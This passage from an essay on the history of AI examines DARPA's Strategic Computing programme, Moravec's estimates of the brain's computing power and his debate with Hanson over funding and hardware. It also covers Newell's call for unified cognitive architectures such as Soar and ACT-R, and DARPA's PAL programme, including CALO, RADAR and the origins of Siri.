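DARPA supported the Connection Machine, which had as many as 65,536 small processors, and a series of parallel machines from Intel. In March 1991 the Connection Machine's makers claimed a record of 5.2 billion arithmetic operations per second, and two months later an Intel machine reached 8.6 billion. The planners had thought that ten billion instructions per second would allow a machine to see, hear, speak and think like a person. Arithmetic operations and instructions are different units, and these computers were far too large for a vehicle, but the programme came close to its speed target within eight years.

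AI researchers could do little with this speed. Parallel machines work best on problems that split into many similar pieces, such as weather simulation, but much of 1980s AI consisted of long chains of reasoning in which each step depended on the one before. Kahn had described this difficulty in a May 1983 draft of the plan, and his successors never solved it.

Speech and vision research both received more money and faster computers, with very different results. By the autumn of 1989 a Carnegie Mellon program called Sphinx could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy in nearly real time. A dozen or so years earlier, the Bakers' program had needed an hour for a sentence. Roland and Shiman attribute a good share of this progress to computing power, though methods had also improved. They judge that vision benefited least from computing power of all the AI fields in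 the programme. Computers could process the pictures, but nobody had an algorithm that could interpret them reliably, and researchers were less optimistic in the early 1990s than they had been ten years before.

The most likely reason is that speech researchers already had a method that worked, though slowly, and vision researchers did not. This explanation favours McCarthy's side of the 1976 argument. Moravec could have replied that the fastest computers of 1991 were still about ten times slower than he estimated vision required, and that hardly any vision researchers could experiment on one for years at a time.

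### Why the parts never connected

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", and much of their evidence concerns management. They count at least eight short-lived schemes for running the programme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to carry out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. Ohlander wanted a single contractor in each field of AI to combine everyone's results into a working system. After he left too, his successors applied the idea only fitfully. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 took up most of the next director's attention. In 1991 DARPA put hardware and software into separate offices, and by then the hardware side was pursuing speed for its own sake, with a target of a trillion operations per second.

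The effects reached two Californian companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, which had contracts to build a general expert system, a framework that anyone could fill with rules for a new subject. This was the most general software in the programme, and the applications were supposed to depend on it. When IntelliCorp's head of research left in 1987, the remaining researchers each worked on their own part and nobody worked on fitting the parts together. Teknowledge's version was late and fell short of its goals. Each application ended up with software written specially for it.

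Roland and Shiman's comparison with the Apollo programme weakens the case for the integration explanation. Apollo's engineers already had their components or were close to having them, so joining them was a matter of time and money. DARPA had to invent its components before it could design the connections between them. The Army's vehicle, for example, had no reliable way to interpret pictures, and better management would not have given it one.

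The integration that DARPA attempted also differed from the kind in Goertzel's explanation. Roland and Shiman use "connection" for links between researchers, companies and military customers as well as between pieces of technology. No one planned a single system with all the abilities in the pyramid. Vision was mainly for the vehicle, speech for the cockpit and written language for the fleet. If every connection had worked, DARPA would have had three impressive narrow systems with some shared tools.

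Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the problem was more fundamental. He had written that AI had not yet found any unifying principles, and that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for one special task at a time. He therefore doubted that a general expert system was possible, and told both companies to expect no further support for that work after their contracts ended.

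### How much of the money went to general AI

The obvious argument against the funding explanation is that governments finally spent large sums on AI and did not get general AI. One reply is that they had paid for something else. Figures from the National Research Council for American federal spending on AI, in millions of dollars, help to judge this:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
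| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 31.0 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Strategic Computing | 49.0 | 63.0 | 116.0 | 92.0 | 115.0 |

The five-year total is just over $1 billion. The row for Strategic Computing probably includes chips and parallel computers, because $49 million is almost exactly what DARPA had planned to spend on the entire programme in its first year. Officials classed all of this money as applied research, and about 60 per cent of the programme's funds went to industry. The council warns that such labels are somewhat arbitrary. Sponsors also funded basic research on AI, and that spending nearly doubled, to $86 million a year.

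In the draft plan of May 1983, the three applications accounted for $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase, less than a fifth and a smaller share than their fame suggests. Their influence exceeded their share of the budget, because demonstrations and deadlines also shaped the work of people who were supposed to be doing research. The general expert system got very little. Teknowledge's contract began at $1.8 million for two years, and in 1986 its manager at DARPA asked for another $5.4 million. The contract and the request together come to under 1 per cent of what Strategic Computing spent.

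So the reply is largely right. The programme paid for narrow AI and produced better narrow AI, as we would expect if the funding explanation is correct. Besides the Navy's planning system, one example was DART, a military logistics program. By some accounts, its use in the Gulf War of 1991 repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing.

DARPA might not have achieved general AI even if it had spent the same money differently. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work on Teknowledge's general expert system, had more reason than most to blame his sponsors, but he wrote in 1993 that the expert systems of the time "had no hope of producing" a general, human-like intelligence. More money for that approach would probably have produced larger systems that disappointed in the same way. Pomerleau's network suggests that funding a wider range of approaches would have been a better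 bet, but nobody in 1983 could have said which ones to choose.

A defender of the funding explanation can also argue that a billion dollars was not very much. Moravec had hoped for an effort on the scale of Apollo, which cost about a hundred times as much as Strategic Computing in real terms. Strategic Computing's funding was also unsteady, with cuts only three years after the programme began.

This is fair, but it soon becomes an argument about hardware. DARPA was aiming for ten billion instructions per second, one ten-thousandth of what Moravec later estimated for the whole brain. Even at a million dollars apiece, which would have been cheap, 10,000 such machines would have cost $10 billion, excluding software. That was ten times the entire programme's budget.

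## 1998: Moravec's brain estimate and the thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec's later estimate for the whole brain was 100 million MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. His new explanation for AI's slow progress was that AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general had become about a hundred thousand times more powerful. He said more about money in his replies to other researchers' published comments than he had in the paper.

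### From the retina to the brain

Moravec again started from vision, this time from the retina alone, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He kept his 1976 figures of a million nerve fibres and ten pictures a second, and treated the signal in each fibre as the detection of an edge or a movement in one small patch of the picture. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

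1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. If the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina does, the whole brain needs

100,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's 1998 estimate was about 100 times his estimate from the 1970s. In the 1980s, as he recalled in 2004, he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by neuron count and got ten trillion operations per second. He later scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS.

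Moravec's 100 million MIPS, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating what a very efficient program would need to do the same job as a group of a thousand or so neurons, so the figure depends on somebody being able to write or train such a program.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory matched his estimate of its speed. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), the brain stores 100 million megabytes, and computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS. He suggested that people prefer this ratio because it lets a machine go through its whole memory in about a second, a comfortable interval for a human user. Even if he was right, the memory figure is not an independent measurement of the brain's speed.

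The size of the retina is the weakest number in the calculation. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Lucente, Taloni and colleagues (2023), in *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, photographed about 14 square centimetres of retina and cite scans of 73 eyes that averaged 13.63 square centimetres. At Moravec's thickness, a retina of that average area has a volume of about 0.7 cubic centimetres. The brain is then about 2,200 times as large, and his method gives 2.2 million MIPS. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, which would raise the result to about 7 million MIPS.

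Moravec himself said that the best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS. With a more accurate figure for the retina, he would have had to conclude that computers about as powerful as the brain already existed and cost tens of millions of dollars each. He probably also erred in the other direction, by putting the retina at only 1,000 MIPS. As Carlsmith points out, the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light.

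### Why cheap machines, and why the 2020s

Moravec did not think anyone would use a supercomputer to imitate one person. Such machines cost about $20 million and scientists needed them for physical simulations, while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He therefore tried to estimate when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000.

A personal computer in 1997 provided a little over 100 MIPS, so it had to become a million times faster to match Moravec's estimate for the brain, which takes 20 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every year. Starting from 1997, these rates give 2037, 2027 and 2017. Moravec wrote that home computers would get there before 2030. His hardware forecast was not far off. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a graphics chip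 that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost around $10,000. Moravec's estimate was also 10¹⁴, but in instructions per second rather than floating-point operations.

Moravec's estimate covers only the computing power needed to run a mind. He expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, and then copy the results, but his forecast did not account for this training. If the computing power available at a given price doubled every year, a computer 1,000 times as powerful would reach the same price ten years later. Training would have to wait until then unless somebody was willing to pay for a supercomputer.

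### The comparison with Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Moravec used the match to check his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on special chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers took about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10¹² instructions per second,

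or about 3 million MIPS, to keep up. This is about a thirtieth of 100 million MIPS. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the estimate.

This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Moravec had put the brain at 10 billion MIPS, he would have needed an efficiency of about 1 in 3,000, which sounds no less plausible for an activity so unlike anything people evolved to do. The comparison counts a little against very low estimates, since a brain capable of 2 million MIPS could hardly use 3 million on chess. But even this assumes that a chess program has to work the way Deep Blue did, and later programs have played as well with far less computation.

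### Sandberg's count

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist whose comments appeared with Hanson's, thought the retina was a poor guide to the rest of the brain. The retina is highly specialised and has to be flat, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons, because the brain and retina are built so differently. He put the brain at 100 billion to a trillion neurons and the retina at 100 million, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. He wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". He must have meant too large, because his smaller ratio reduces the total to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

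He then made a separate estimate by counting events in the cortex, and this one did come out higher than Moravec's:

- The cortex has about 30 billion cells, in columns of around 100 that each act as a unit. Sandberg rounded this to 10⁸ columns.
- Each column connects to about 1 per cent of the others, which makes 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ links.
- Each link carries about 100 spikes (the brief electrical pulses neurons send) per second, or 10¹⁶ spikes in all.
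- At one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS.

The result depends heavily on the rate of 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith puts the average for a neuron at between 0.1 and 1, and strongly doubts that it is as high as 100. At one spike a second per link, Sandberg's total falls to Moravec's 100 million MIPS. But the total stays at 10 billion if each link carries the spikes of all the hundred or so neurons in a column.

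Moravec replied that volume was the better measure because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones with the same materials and energy. He also objected to counting spikes, telling Sandberg that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". This focus on the result is the main strength of his method, because an engineer who wants a machine to find edges does not need to copy every event in the tissue that finds them. Its main weakness is that nobody could say what most of the brain computes, so Moravec had to assume that the retina was typical.

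The disagreement has only a modest effect on the date. A factor of 100 is just under seven doublings, so if Sandberg was right, cheap machines would match the brain about seven years later if computing power doubled every year, or 13 years later if it doubled every two years. Anyone who accepted the rest of Moravec's argument would still have expected them by about the middle of the century.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

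Many AI researchers scoffed at the idea of human-level machines within a few decades. Computers had barely reached the level of an insect after fifty years of work, and some thought a few more centuries were likelier. Moravec answered that for thirty of those years the computers available to AI programs had hardly improved at all. His account of the typical machines goes like this:

| Period | Typical computers in AI | Approximate price | Speed |
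|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Basic personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

After 1990, computer prices had little further to fall, and researchers finally got faster machines. The computing power available to a single AI program reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

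Moravec's figures for the early years are rough. The PDP-1 took ten microseconds to add two numbers, so it ran at no more than 0.1 MIPS. Speeds therefore probably rose severalfold during the 1960s, but they do look nearly flat from the PDP-10 to the Sun-3.

Computing power stayed flat only for typical machines, however. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, cite a finding by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that the computation used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, which is a millionfold increase over thirty years. Longer runs on a 1-MIPS computer could explain only part of that increase, since a year is less than 9,000 times as long as an hour. At least some researchers must have had much faster machines, or the trend was uneven and most of the growth came outside these years.

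Moravec pointed to some exceptions. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and oil exploration and intelligence work also had access to large computers. Chess programs improved steadily over the same forty years, from atrocious play in 1958 to Deep Blue. Moravec attributed this to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions a machine could explore. This is some of his best evidence, because chess improved with the fast computers that the rest of AI lacked, but chess suits fast computers unusually well. Wlodzislaw Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence who also took part in the exchange with Hanson, noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had also emphasised fast machines and had achieved little.

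Progress after 1990 also fits Moravec's account. Programs that read printed text appeared when common computers reached about 10 MIPS, and relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

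### Where the money went

A program's speed depends on the price of its computer and on how much computing a dollar buys. In *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book on robots, Moravec wrote that as the cost of computing fell, "the money available fell just as fast." By his account, the price of a typical AI computer had dropped by a factor of 10,000 by 1990, from about $10 million to about $1,000, which cancelled almost all the gains from better electronics.

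Industry had built much faster computers by the 1980s, but by Moravec's account AI researchers could not afford them, so the hardware explanation depends on the funding explanation.

Spending on each computer fell, but funding for the field as a whole did not. American federal spending on basic AI research nearly doubled between 1984 and 1988, in the same decade that researchers moved from $100,000 computers to $10,000 ones. Most of the drop in spending per computer in those years must have come from dividing the money among more people and machines, which Moravec also mentions. He told Hanson that even "the few millions spent on it over decades" would not have bought a serious supercomputer. That figure is far too low for all AI research, since federal spending alone was much higher, but it could be roughly right for what laboratories spent on computers. The field could therefore have afforded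 a few supercomputers, but only by employing fewer people.

Moravec's prices allow a rough estimate of how much thrift may have delayed AI research. In 1990 a dollar bought a thousandth of a MIPS, so $10 million would have bought 10,000 MIPS, spread across many processors. Moravec thought that was enough to find solid objects in clutter, a task that took vision programs an hour or so on a 10-MIPS computer. If speeds doubled every year from 1 MIPS in 1990, ordinary AI programs would not reach 10,000 MIPS until about 2003, so thrift may have delayed some work in vision by up to 13 years. Thrift can't explain the absence of AGI in 1990, because 10,000 MIPS was only a ten-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

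Laboratories also struggled to use the fast machines they did get. Several received a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and in 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company that made it. He tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on the machine. Passing data between processors took so long that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while the workstation on his desk already provided 20. He told Hanson that two workstations would have been cheaper and more convenient, and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

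David Villa, another reader, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI now, if that would come close to matching a human mind. Moravec answered that the project would need hundreds of millions at least, and that few people with money thought it would pay off. He was content to work patiently towards AI in about 2020, because computing power grows only in proportion to the money spent but multiplies over time. He added that governments had put very large sums into projects such as automatic translation in the 1960s, but the computers had been so inadequate that even this money could not make up the difference. If that is right, funding mattered much less in the 1960s than it did later, when enough money could have bought a useful machine.

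### Hanson's two objections

Hanson asked whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one any AI researcher had. If it was the typical computer, the field could have sped up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990, but he had mostly described typical ones.

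Moravec accepted part of this. He calculated that taking the computers from 99 per cent of AI laboratories and giving them to the other 1 per cent would have multiplied the computing power of each of those laboratories by 100, an advantage of about seven years. But he expected the political fallout to cut the field's funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still speed up progress. He was right, since a tenth of a hundredfold gain is a tenfold gain, equivalent to a little over three years of progress if computing power doubles every year.

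Pressed on this, Moravec conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". His example was a few researchers suddenly getting 100 trillion operations per second, which is exactly his estimate for the human brain. He was granting, in effect, that researchers with a computer as powerful as the brain would still have a lot of work to do before they produced human-level AI. He maintained only that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances".

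Hanson's other objection, that a lack of knowledge held back progress on many problems, also cast doubt on Moravec's evidence. Moravec's examples of steady progress were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these subjects because they seemed to need so much computing power. Progress in them would therefore follow the speed of computers, and is weak evidence about a problem such as common sense, where a program may need to know millions of facts. Typing in the facts for Lenat's Cyc would have taken just as long with a faster computer.

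Hanson asked Moravec whether acquiring terabytes of knowledge might fail to keep pace with hardware, and Moravec did not answer directly. He could have pointed to a passage in his own paper about programs that learn. Faster computers also help such programs acquire knowledge from examples, as they did in reading print. In 1998 this worked for letters and speech sounds, but nobody had shown that it would work for common sense, so Hanson had the stronger argument on the evidence of the time.

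### A thousand researchers or ten

On 28 March 1998 Moravec offered a simple model of the choice between spending on researchers and spending on computers. In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with its support. That computer provides 100 MIPS in year 1, and full human performance takes 100 million MIPS. In any given year, computing power is proportional to the money spent on it, and the cost of the same computing power halves every year.

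In one of Moravec's scenarios, a thousand researchers with baseline computers cost $200 million a year, half for people and half for machines. They succeed in year 20, when the baseline computer has become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings at one doubling a year. In his other scenarios, fewer researchers share the same machines. If each has *m* times as much computing power, they reach the target log₂ *m* years sooner.

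| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Computing power for each, against baseline | Success in year | Total cost per year | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 20 | $200 million | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 2 | 19 | $150 million | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 8 | 17 | $112.5 million | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | 100 | 14 | $101 million | 140 |

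The success dates are Moravec's, and the last two columns follow from his assumptions. The total cost falls because he reallocates only the machine budget and leaves the dismissed researchers' salaries unspent. With ten researchers, those salaries come to $99 million a year. Spending that on computers too would give each researcher 199 times the baseline power instead of 100 times, and they would succeed about a year earlier. The gain can never be much more than a year, because salaries were only half the original budget and spending them on machines can at most double the computing power.

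The number of researcher-years matters far more. Ten people would have to make in 140 researcher-years all the discoveries that a thousand people make in 20,000. Moravec did not believe they could, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Even if they succeeded, the result would cost $10 million a year to run, so few people could use it for several more years. The cost would not fall to $100,000 until about year 20, when the thousand researchers would have finished anyway.

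The model assumes that hardware was the main obstacle, so it can't show this. In every scenario, AI arrives as soon as computers are fast enough, provided researchers have finished their work by then, and the model doesn't determine whether they have.

### The missing production function

Hanson replied the same day that this was "the start of a model", but that it still needed the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. A production function, which is what economists call a formula for output in terms of inputs, would be better still. It would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers with computers of a given speed. Given the number of trials needed and the expected improvement in hardware, one could then work out the best research plan.

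Moravec had no such numbers. His closest attempt was an argument that evolution had produced intelligence in at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments, a limit far too loose for planning a research programme. Hanson pointed out that without better information, the best plan might be an odd one. If a larger workforce caused no loss of efficiency, the field should stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

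Economists later estimated functions of roughly this kind. Douglas and Verstyuk use

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where Y is AI research output, K is total computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a constant that stands for productivity. They took the exponents from American research and development as a whole, where pay makes up about 80 per cent of the value the industry adds. With no further adjustment of the exponents, the formula fits the growth of AI papers, patents and benchmark scores reasonably well, in some cases over five decades.

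Under this formula, dismissing researchers greatly reduces output. Moravec's scenarios leave total computing power unchanged in any given year, so only L changes. Output falls to 57 per cent with 500 researchers, 19 per cent with 125 and 2.5 per cent with ten. Spending the saved salaries on computers would raise the last figure only to 2.9 per cent. But pay in the wider research industry is indirect evidence about AI, and papers and patents are a poor measure of progress towards AGI.

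Other formulas allow for sharper limits. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses one with a separate number, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily computing power and intellectual work can replace each other. When this elasticity is low, adding researchers without adding computers soon achieves very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, computing power for experiments and data as separate possible bottlenecks, which allows for something like Hanson's point about knowledge.

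Moravec could still object that the functions in the first two of these studies treat computing power only as a total, so a thousand 1-MIPS computers give the same K as one 1,000-MIPS computer. His explanation for the lost thirty years depends on the difference between those two cases, because some experiments are impractical on any number of slow computers in separate offices.

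## 1973 to 2012: attempts to join the parts of a mind into one system

Moravec's model counted researchers and computers but left out the work of fitting a thousand people's discoveries together. Allen Newell, who had written the 1957 forecast with Simon, thought psychologists were neglecting this work. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), he admired the experiments presented at a symposium but doubted that they would ever add up to a theory of the mind. He went on to develop a single program that he hoped would provide one. In the 2000s DARPA tried something similar on a larger scale, paying hundreds of researchers to combine their programs into one office assistant.

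### Newell's complaint

Newell listed 59 phenomena that experimenters had found, such as people's tendency to remember the last items on a list best. He also listed 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or in parallel. He guessed that thirty more years of such experiments would produce another hundred phenomena and another forty questions. The questions never seemed to get settled, because people can do the same task by different methods. Whenever an experiment seemed to decide a question, somebody could propose another method that explained the result equally well.

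Newell thought psychologists' theories lacked a control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. He called it "the glue". A list of the operations in a programming language, such as adding and printing, is not enough to predict what a program will do without the rules that put them in order. Psychologists had detailed theories of memory, but they made up a new control structure for each task.

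Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write programs that performed an experimental task from start to finish, study everything involved in one complex task such as chess, or build one program that performed many tasks, perhaps all those in an intelligence test. He spent much of his later career on the third, until his death in 1992, according to a 2015 post on the blog Mind Hacks with the same title as his paper.

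Newell was too optimistic in thinking that AI did not have the same problem. He believed that AI was accumulating results, because new programs did everything the old ones had done and more. But funding for Shakey, the robot in the Life article, had ended in 1972. Shakey combined a camera, a planning program and simple commands in English. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) write in *DARPA's Impact on AI* that the agency stayed interested in Shakey's reasoning but not in the robot itself. For the next decade, DARPA mostly funded work on the separate parts.

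### How Soar works

Newell's single program for many tasks became Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a design that determines which components a mind has and how they exchange information. The design stays the same from task to task, while the knowledge in the system changes. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) gave the ultimate goal of work on such architectures as a foundation for "general intelligent behavior".

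Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a recent version. A working memory holds what the agent currently perceives, wants and is thinking about. Long-term memories hold if-then rules, facts and past experiences, and another component handles mental images. These components exchange information through working memory, in a repeating cycle:

1. **Input.** Soar puts new information from the senses into working memory, along with anything it has just retrieved from its long-term memories.
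2. **Elaboration.** Every rule that matches the contents of working memory fires, many of them in parallel. Some rules draw conclusions, such as that a block is close enough to pick up. Others propose operators, which are actions the agent could take, or state preferences between them. This phase ends when no more rules fire.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the preferences and chooses one operator.
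4. **Application.** The rules for carrying out that operator fire. They may change working memory or write a command, for example to move an arm.
5. **Output.** Soar sends the commands to the components concerned, and the cycle begins again.

When researchers use Soar to model people, they take choosing and applying one operator to last about 50 milliseconds.

A Soar agent building a tower might have three blocks it could move, each on top of another block. One rule proposes moving each block to the table. A second rule rejects moving the block that already belongs to the tower, leaving two proposals. If no rule ranks one above the other, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to make this choice, and runs the same cycle there. The agent might imagine each move and compare the results. Once it has a preference, it returns to the original problem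 and moves the chosen block. A learning process called chunking condenses the reasoning into a new rule, so the agent can choose immediately next time.

An impasse also occurs when no rule proposes an operator, or when the agent has chosen one but does not know how to carry it out. Soar plans whenever it can't decide what to do, so it needs no separate planning component. This design is a serious answer to Newell's complaint about missing control structures, because the same cycle has to handle every task.

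Laird also gives an example of a question that the components can answer only by working together. An agent is asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw that person's sister. The agent has to understand the instructions, form the image and rotate it to read "MOM". It then looks up its mother's sister among its facts and searches its past experiences for the last time it saw her.

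### ACT-R, and what architectures leave out

The other long-lived architecture is ACT-R, whose main developer is the psychologist John Anderson. ACT-R's primary purpose is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build capable agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) traces several differences to these aims. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of information, while Soar's has no size limit. ACT-R applies one rule per cycle, chosen by how well it fits the situation and how useful it has been. ACT-R has no equivalent of Soar's substates.

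Facts in ACT-R become harder to retrieve if the agent has not used them recently or often. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), this affects both whether a fact is available and how long retrieval takes. Such limits help ACT-R reproduce human forgetting and delays, but they make complex agents harder to build, and designers often add extra buffers for a particular task.

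Researchers have used cognitive architectures for robots, military simulations and tutoring programs, according to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). None of these systems amounted to AGI. An architecture connects the components, but somebody still has to provide most of the knowledge. Chunking helps only a little, because it stores conclusions that the agent could already reach by reasoning, which makes the agent faster but adds no new knowledge about the world. Hanson's point about knowledge therefore applies to Soar as it did to Cyc.

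Soar has joined reasoning, memory and action in one working system for about forty years without producing general intelligence. This counts against the simple view that general intelligence has lagged because the parts of a mind had not been integrated. Some of the components, such as vision, may plausibly have been too weak for the connections to matter, but in that case integration was not the only thing missing.

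Researchers did not agree on one architecture either. Brachman and his co-authors cite a survey that covered more than 900 projects and catalogued 84 architectures. In 2017, the developers of Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, did publish a shared outline called the Common Model of Cognition, 25 years after Newell's death.

### An assistant for the office

DARPA funded mostly separate technologies in the 1990s, after the Pilot's Associate had disappointed. It returned to whole systems in 2002, when Ronald Brachman took over its computing office. The main result was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme. In July 2003 DARPA announced the first awards, $22 million to the research institute SRI International and $7 million to Carnegie Mellon.

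SRI's part was CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, which was supposed to reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and cope with surprises. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* puts the whole programme at $150 million over five years (about $250 million today), with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. That is about a tenth of what Strategic Computing cost in real terms, but a much larger share of it went towards a single system.

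In practice CALO did office work. It could collect the documents its user needed for a meeting, transcribe the discussion, track who had promised to do what and draft slides. MIT Technology Review's *software that learns from users* (2007) reported that each group of researchers worked on pieces of the system, and a team at SRI had to fit them together.

DARPA tested the whole CALO system every year. It measured how much CALO improved after a week of learning, and could stop the project if the result was too poor. The tests gave researchers a reason to care about more than their own part of the system, but Brachman and his co-authors, one of whom managed PAL, call preparing for them "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive".

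### What the tests measured

Carnegie Mellon's part of the programme was RADAR, an assistant for people with too much email. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues (2008), in *RADAR*, asked volunteers to take over a four-day conference from an organiser who could no longer do the job. The volunteers had two hours to deal with a crisis, such as the loss of a block of rooms, and 119 messages, some containing requests and others irrelevant. Outside evaluators wrote the messages and decided how to score the results, from 0 to 1.

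Some volunteers had only ordinary office software, and others also had a human assistant. The rest used RADAR, either untrained or after a period of simulated use that it could learn from.

| Help available | Score in year 2 | Score in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Office software | 0.402 | 0.409 |
| Office software and a human assistant | Not tested | 0.525 |
| RADAR before learning | 0.509 | 0.534 |
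| RADAR after learning | 0.630 | 0.705 |

In year 3, trained RADAR raised the score by 0.296 compared with office software. Learning accounted for 0.171 of this, or 58 per cent. The rest came from tools built for this kind of work, such as a program for allocating rooms. With those tools, even untrained RADAR helped about as much as a human assistant, though the human could have helped with many other things. RADAR's designers had specified the types of task in advance.

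The experiment showed that RADAR was useful and that it learned, but it did not measure the benefit of integration, because no volunteers used the same components separately. Unconnected tools might have scored 0.5 or 0.7.

The volunteers also did some of the integration themselves. RADAR's program for recognising tasks in email scored 0.67 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. The volunteers checked its suggestions and corrected mistakes before they affected later steps. An agent working without people would have needed a much better recogniser, or some way of detecting its own errors.

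### The parts that people kept

Siri is the best-known result of the programme. SRI set up a company to develop it in 2007, Apple bought the company in April 2010, and Siri appeared on the iPhone 4S in October 2011, according to SRI's *Siri*. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, used the full system every day, but he also developed a much lighter set of tools for connecting programs. The company built Siri on those tools rather than on the full system.

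Military users adopted even smaller pieces. The US Strategic Command had an internal news site with more than 25,000 users, who risked missing important items among the rest. *SKIPAL* (Lange, Lai and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team added three learning components from PAL to recommend items, group them by topic and sort them into categories. At first the team also used the topic program for recommendations. In a 2008 trial with 16 users, it did better than a list sorted by date, but a simpler program that learned each user's keywords did better still. The Navy adopted RADAR's text classifier to sort fault reports for a fighter aircraft.

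The same thing had happened in an earlier DARPA project, Command Post of the Future, which began in the late 1990s. Officers and programmers developed it together, and along the way they dropped the speech and gesture recognition and the heavier reasoning programs. The version the Army adopted let commanders share maps and other displays.

Customers had access to whole systems but usually chose a part, which is some evidence against the view that whole systems are worth much more than their parts. They may have wanted a particular job done, as the funding explanation predicts. The whole may also not yet have worked well enough to justify its complexity. Both reasons probably applied to CALO.

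### A desert race

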